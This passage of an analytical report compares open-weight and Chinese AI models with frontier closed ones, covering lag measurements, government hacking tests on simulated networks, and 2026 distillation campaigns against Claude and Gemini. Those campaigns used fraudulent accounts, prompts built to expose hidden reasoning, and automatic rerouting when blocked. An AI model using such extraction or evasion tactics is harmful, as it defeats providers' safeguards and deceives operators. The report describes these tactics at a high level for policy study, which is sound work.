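Later releases influenced the leading labs as well as their followers. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and published little about its training. DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later, and in January 2025 it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and described its methods.

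The success of o1 gave DeepSeek good reason to expect this approach to work. But DeepSeek had already published the main training algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek was therefore already working on the necessary methods, and o1 probably affected how much effort it put into them.

R1 then put pressure on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. It's hard to say which ones. OpenAI released its o3-mini model at the end of January, but it had announced that date in December, before R1 came out.

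R1's effect on OpenAI's openness is easier to see. Days after R1's release in January 2025, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but added that not all of his colleagues agreed. OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2. In August 2025 it published the two gpt-oss models, and Altman told CNBC that the prospect of a world built mostly on Chinese open models had been one of the factors in the decision. Altman had a political reason to stress Chinese competition, but his January comments show that he was already reconsidering OpenAI's policy.

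Google also made OpenAI change course. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported that Altman declared a "code red" three years after ChatGPT had caused similar alarm at Google. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising. A rival's release can therefore lead a company to move staff between projects without doing more work overall.

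The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 is harder to interpret, since both Sacks's attack on regulation and Alibaba's return to publishing flagship weights had other possible causes. The effect on Harvey is clearer, because the company built Tenet on Kimi K3's weights. Without them, Harvey would have needed a different base model, though it could have chosen another open-weight one. The release helped Harvey enter a market, but this does not show that it sped up frontier development.

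## How many months the followers are behind

It took 23 months for a downloadable model equal to GPT-3 to appear, which was long by later standards. For the closed models of 2025 and 2026, estimates of the wait range from two to ten months. The estimates differ partly because of different counting methods and partly because the lag varies by skill. A model can match the leading models at building websites and still be far behind at breaking into a computer network.

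Most estimates cover only open-weight models, since anyone can test them and their release dates are public. A follower that keeps its weights private may be closer to the leaders. In April 2026 Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. That was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same month as Muse Spark, scored 151.6.

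### How to calculate a lag

Raschka used the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the follower's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.
2. Find the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as much. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 1 September 2026.
3. Count the days from then until the follower's weights became public. Moonshot published them on 4 November, 64 days later.

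A follower's lag is the time from the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high to the follower's release date. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) applied this measure to a different Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

When Raschka counted again on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 at its release, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. People waited 64 days for a downloadable equal of Fable 5.1, while the 93 days measure how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of the current best open-weight model. This second figure grows by a day every day until someone publishes stronger weights. Kimi K3's lag, for example, grew from 95 days when its weights came out to 195 when K3.1 Pro's weights replaced it. The average lag over every day of the year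 will therefore usually be longer than the average over release days.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, a little over seven weeks after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. That shorter interval better measures how fast Moonshot caught up, while the 64-day interval matters more to someone worried about unsupervised copies.

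Small differences in score can also change the lag substantially, because the closed frontier rises in steps. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 14 points lower, matching Ergo, its lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64.

For other flagship models, Raschka counted the days to the release of their weights, which came to 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

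### What the main measurements found

Epoch AI averages over days instead of releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The two dates were on average four months apart.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. Because test scores are uncertain (Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 had a range of 148.4 to 159.3), the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed one's, the average lag would have been six months.

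A spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead measured how long open models took to pass a threshold on each benchmark, such as 40% of the problems, after a closed model first passed it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public problems and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private ones.

This method can produce long lags even for a strong model, because a new open model may pass several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. On one reasoning test, Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to reach a score that a closed model had reached about ten months earlier, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier at the time.

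To measure how far behind open-weight models are in hacking, AISI matches them with earlier closed models that did about as well on its tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

| Test | What it covered | How the lag was counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over the period | 3 months |
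| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | Average over every day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Progress Index, used by Raschka | Five flagship models, July 2024 to December 2026 | Days to the release of the weights | About 2 to 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Up to spring 2026 | Time between first passes of a threshold | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Up to spring 2026 | Time between first passes of a threshold | 8 to 10 months |
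| AISI's hacking tests | Open models from January to September 2025 | Closest earlier closed model | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Closest earlier closed model | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, used by Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Date the closed frontier had the same score | 6 to 7 months |

### Why private and unfamiliar tests give longer lags

Public benchmark problems are on the internet, often with their answers, so they can end up in a model's training text. Developers can also train a model on similar problems until its score goes up. Either way, the model may improve more on the test than on the skill the test is supposed to measure. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Its estimate of a four-month lag may therefore be too short.

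The longer lag measured on private benchmarks may be too long. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A badly configured host can lower a model's score and make it look further behind. Some of the tests were also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to material from one, the mathematics test FrontierMath, which could have made closed models look capable earlier than they were.

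Open models also appear to be further behind on unfamiliar tasks, as they do on private questions. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, when Llama 3.1 405B did so. On the Progress Index, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and matched it on the Progress Index, but did not catch up with closed reasoning models on WeirdML. A revised R1 released in May 2025 still had not caught up with o1.

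At least in these models, skills learned for common tests evidently transfer less well to unusual ones. Everyday work probably falls between the two. The leading labs also have more business customers and can learn from how those customers use their models, an advantage that a benchmark may not measure.

The tests a developer chooses to publish are the least reliable guide to how far behind it is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 and found that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results could suggest that Kimi K3 had almost caught up, but a week later two government institutes published very different results.

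### What government testers found on hacking

AISI began publishing these comparisons in July 2026 with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for experts with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

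The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into and take over without help. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, but understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is.

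AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck on the range because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because there are fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the lag might be slightly shorter for an attacker who did.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model cost as much as one with Claude, which makes up for some of the difference in skill.

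On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. The milestones range from easy ones, such as crashing the browser, to the hardest, running the attacker's own code, which lets the attacker take over the target.

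| | ExploitBench score | Average progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | Step 17 of 32 |
| Leading US models, average | 76.2% | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, described the 32.2% as an overall score, but The Decoder makes clear that it comes from ExploitBench. The difference was greatest at the top level, where Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws (CAISI, 2026).

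The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore overstate the practical difference between the models for an ordinary criminal.

AISI's latest results, published on 8 December, put Moonshot much closer. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the new model did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three newer ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released the model's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore considerably further behind on hacking than on general ability, where the Progress Index gave it a lag of 64 days.

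*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain which model did better. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

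The result may understate what Moonshot can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's offensive skills before releasing it. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them does not prove a model could break into a well-defended network.

### Months behind and points behind

A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. In June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind by yaroslavvb's count because it scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The lag measures how long ago the frontier was at GLM-5.2's level, not how far it has moved since.

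In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a hacking test. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts, so by that measure it was less than four months behind. But by then the two best closed models were completing it in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was less than half the average for American models.

Both descriptions are accurate. AISI had counted the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought among the largest it had seen. After a jump like that, followers are suddenly many points behind, but their lag in time still grows by only one day each day. People planning defences need the lag to estimate when an ability will become freely available, and the difference in score to estimate how much worse attacks could then become.

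Kimi K3.1 Pro has already fallen behind newer models. Neither it nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. No open-weight model has shown this ability yet, so the lag is still unknown.

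### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements start from the day a closed model became available to customers or testers. The leading labs finish their models before then, and they don't always release their best ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores sooner with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too short.

The part of the lag that public releases don't show can be long. While Anthropic was holding back its first Claude, its public products would have made it look most of a year behind where it was. Followers have unreleased models too, although Moonshot has released weights soon after launching its models, which suggests that it does not hold finished models back for long.

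For misuse, the lag should be measured from public release dates, because criminals cannot use a model that OpenAI has not released. For a race between companies or governments, the relevant comparison is between the best models each side has internally, and outsiders have no good way to make it.

### Whether the gap is closing

The lag shrank until about January 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared models on the tests of their time, with the best result set at 100. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 averaged 94.1, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. OpenAI had released o1 by then, but DeepSeek-R1 followed within weeks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four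 and eight months.

The lag in general ability has shown no clear trend since early 2025. On the 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown by spring 2026. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 and still trailed the leading American models.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, which is consistent with that but is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months. The gap in points, which rose from 7 to 8, is even harder to interpret because the scale seems to have changed. In October 2025 Epoch AI compared 7 points to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but in its 2026 scores those two models are less than 3 points apart.

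Moonshot then narrowed the gap. Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Kimi K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1, and K3.1 Pro came closer still. But Epoch AI's figures end before either release, and two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was still almost six months behind in December.

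The lag on hacking narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026, and AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 is at the long end of that range. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays within AISI's range, an open-weight model should be able to complete Zero Energy in the first half of that year.

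## How much followers gain by training on a released model's answers

Followers can catch up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of more advanced ones. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on an enormous scale, usually through false accounts. The evidence that it happened is fairly strong. There is much less evidence about how much it helped, and most of it suggests distillation is a useful shortcut but not the main source of followers' progress.

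### From prompts to a trained model

A developer that wants to distil another company's model usually works through five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The developer gathers questions and tasks in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing software. A typical set has about a million prompts, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and finding good ones is often the hardest part.
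2. Collect the answers. Software sends the prompts to the stronger model, which researchers call the teacher, and saves the replies.
3. Filter them. The developer throws out wrong, repetitive or badly written answers. It can run computer code to see whether it works, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.
4. Train on what is left. The developer's own model, the student, learns to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece, as it earlier learned to predict text from the internet.
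5. Continue with reinforcement learning. The student attempts tasks many times, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

The fourth step helps explain why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. A student model learns to repeat phrases that recur in its teacher's answers, including the teacher's name.

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student model to match the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for a rival to do the same, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A rival usually has to train on the text of the answers instead.

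It can ask the teacher for three kinds of text:

- Final answers show the student what a good reply looks like, but not how to work one out.
- Written reasoning is the long working that many recent models produce before they answer. It shows the student each intermediate step. Most leading labs hide it or show only a summary, so a distiller has to trick the teacher into revealing it or ask for a reconstruction.
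- Grades are the teacher's scores for the student's own attempts. The student never copies the teacher's words, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards attempts that score well.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes a huge number of attempts. Lambert argues that followers could not afford to have a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 grade them all, and that such grades are unreliable.

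### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built for about $600, made distillation look easy in March 2023. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people, had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more with answers, and trained the smallest LLaMA model on the result. In a small blind comparison, testers preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's.

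Two months later, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed why such comparisons could mislead. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. (A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.) People rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except where the training examples closely resembled the test.

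Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident tone and tidy structure but not its knowledge. Starting from a larger model improved the results, while adding more imitation data barely helped. They concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models than by copying closed ones.

### What reasoning and agent data changed

Distillation became more valuable once models started writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples that its R1 model helped produce. One Alibaba model with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

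These problems have definite answers, so the student could not have earned its score by copying style. A student can also learn a lot from very few examples. A team led from Stanford nearly doubled another 32-billion-weight model's score on the same competition by training it on 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The base model probably had most of the mathematical knowledge already and needed to learn how to work through a problem at length. Google later hid Gemini's full reasoning, and Interconnects suggests the likely reason was fear of distillation.

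Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, produce another useful kind of data. A record of an agent repairing a program shows which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it did when a test failed. The internet contains few such records. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that Claude's skill as an agent made it a much more valuable teacher than earlier versions, though he expected the advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

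The mathematics results come from small models trained on the answers of much stronger ones. A follower whose model is already close to the frontier gains less from each answer, except in areas where the model is still weak.

### The accusations of 2026

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of getting past restrictions to collect the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI described attempts to recreate its whole training process. Also in February 2026, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose its reasoning.

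Anthropic published the most detailed figures on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that spread the requests across many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

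In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic published still higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the new figure for Alibaba, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the one for Moonshot.

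| When Anthropic reported it | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| September 2026, for May to July | Moonshot | More than 23 million |
| September 2026, for May to July | Alibaba | More than 151 million |

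The two figures for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so they cannot be added together. The September report also accused Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime, bringing its total to seven Chinese developers.

Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on Claude's coding and use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek also collected Claude's inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

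Anthropic gave fairly specific grounds for naming the companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax switched almost half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A rival can therefore start collecting training data from a model within a day of its public release, even if the developer keeps the weights private.

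American officials supported the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

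Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June accusation. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also asked for comment and had received none by publication. Its article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge about false accounts. Tian also had a connection to a company that Anthropic later accused.

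### Comparing the data with what training needs

In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens of text, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compared this with the first stage of fine-tuning for Olmo 3, an Ai2 model he had worked on, which used about 20 billion tokens of examples. The table applies his assumption to the other campaigns and also lists the amount of text Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on in 2025.

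| Data | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges, reported in February | 1.5–4 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, reported in February | 150–400 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges, May to July | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Qwen3's initial training text | 36 trillion |

Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba had access to far more text than a developer needs to fine-tune a model, though much less than it needs to train one from scratch. DeepSeek had enough exchanges for little more than an experiment. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model, and thought a small team had probably collected them without most of the company knowing.

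These estimates probably overstate the amount of useful training data. An agent's software often sends the earlier conversation again at every step, so the same text can count many times. Some of the exchanges also had purposes other than training. The security agencies report that MiniMax used Claude to write and check its own software, a benefit any paying customer gets. According to The Next Web, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

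The number of answers a follower trains on is a poor guide to how much it gains. The 1,000 Gemini examples helped a great deal, while a huge collection can do harm. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers. The best teacher is frequently a smaller model that nobody expected to work well, so followers still need skilled researchers to make use of the answers they collect.

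### How much of the followers' progress this explains

The security agencies wrote that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In February, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

Beren (2026), who works at the American developer Zyphra, disagrees with both in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren argues that copied answers mainly give a model a start on a new kind of problem, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. The hard parts of that stage are building varied tasks and checking the results reliably, which a follower cannot copy from Claude's answers.

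DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a developer can train a reasoning model without first copying another model's answers. It trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked examples beforehand. The process was less efficient and the model had some odd habits, but it learned to reason. Lambert broadly agrees with Beren and adds that producing the student's own attempts accounts for most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so distillation does not remove that computing.

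Distillation can still matter under their argument. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds at a task, and training on examples from a stronger model is a quick way to get the first successes. A follower without those examples could pay experts to write solutions, or sample a very large number of attempts and keep the few that work. Both take time, and saving several weeks matters a lot to a company that is only months behind. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a follower enters an area where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

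Some details in the agencies' advisory weaken their stronger claim. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data to train R1 and V3. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes one of the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly.

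The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thought any effect was unlikely because Fable 5 had appeared only about five weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The agencies may have had evidence that he lacked. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model. Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers at the end of training, which might have improved particular skills but would have been too late to shape most of the model.

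Changes over time in the gap between the best American and Chinese models also don't show how much distillation helps. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank worried about distillation, measures the gap with Epoch AI's index. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened while the campaigns continued. Earlier copying may have gone unreported, and the gap might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP itself warns that the figures cannot separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese engineering.

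Everyone in this argument has an interest in it. Anthropic sells the product that others are copying and wants tighter controls on chip exports. Zyphra trains on other models' answers, and Lambert has built open models that way. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who are alarmed by distillation and want the US government to put the companies on a trade blacklist, call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed".

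They also suggest that distillation may lead Americans to overestimate China. If a Chinese model owes part of its score to Claude, its developer may be less able to advance alone than the score suggests. But a model can surpass the one it learned from if its developer adds enough training of its own. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert believes was partly its teacher.

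Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would set followers back temporarily, with independent developers such as Moonshot hurt most. Large technology companies have other data, such as ByteDance's videos and the records Xiaomi gets from its devices. Followers could also hire Chinese experts to write examples, as American labs do through companies such as Scale and Surge. Beren thinks Chinese developers train on other models' answers mainly because it is cheaper and easier than managing people.

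### American developers learn from Chinese models too

Some American developers train on the answers of Chinese models. The start-up Thinking Machines did its own initial training for its Inkling model. It then began fine-tuning the model on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also build products directly on Chinese open models, as Harvey did with Kimi K3.

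Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights and licensed others to build on them, whereas the leading labs' terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. An American start-up that wants to train on a strong model's answers may therefore find it easier to use a Chinese model than an American one. If Kimi K2.5 was itself trained on Claude's answers, some of Claude's skill will have reached an American competitor through a Chinese model.

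Distillation is also harder to prevent when the teacher model's weights are public. Chinese developers already learn from one another's models, and Lambert expects strong open-weight models to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. Once one follower has learned a skill and published its weights, others can learn it from that follower's model without querying the original developer's.

### Attempts to stop it

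The labs defend against distillation in several ways. They check customers' identities more carefully, especially for the education, research and start-up programmes that distillers have exploited. They hide the model's full reasoning. They look for patterns across requests, such as thousands of similar prompts from linked accounts. They also share what they find with other labs and cloud companies, because a distiller that one company bans can move to another.

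The security agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful for training. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without being told. The agencies report that some distillers check the quality of the data they collect to spot this kind of defence, and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked.

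On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a White House memorandum on "adversarial distillation". He described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. Kratsios also acknowledged that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

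A day earlier, a House of Representatives committee had approved a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank where Bearman works, criticised the memorandum for lacking specific ways to hold anyone accountable. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. By September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

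There is no sign that the memorandum deterred anyone. The campaign Anthropic described to the senators began the day before Kratsios signed the memorandum and continued for six weeks. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba all took place after the signing. The memorandum may still have helped, since the agencies' September advisory gave companies the kind of warning Kratsios had promised.

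Technical defences seem to have done more. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that distillers were getting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of it than before. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

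That is a large reduction, but Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. If some distillers have found ways to avoid detection, the true reduction is smaller. Even a 90% fall in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with Claude, without contacting Anthropic at all. Martindale describes this as much harder to stop than direct campaigns. Lambert doubts that any lab can fully prevent distillation while it sells access through an API. A lab could offer its best model only inside its own products, but he thinks none will risk giving up the API business.

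The new defences may eventually show how much distillation helped followers. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared only 11 days after Anthropic's announcement, so Moonshot could have collected much of its data before the defences took full effect. Models that followers train in 2027 will be a better test. If those models fall further behind in coding and agent work, where Claude was the model followers most often distilled, but keep pace elsewhere, distillation probably mattered more than Beren and Lambert think.

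## Whether the cost of computing power and limits on chips hold followers back

A follower that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them, and the leading labs have far more chips than most followers. But the best open-weight models trail theirs by only a few months in general ability, even though the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

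### Why old abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

In 2017, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what such falling costs mean for leaders and followers with a simple model:

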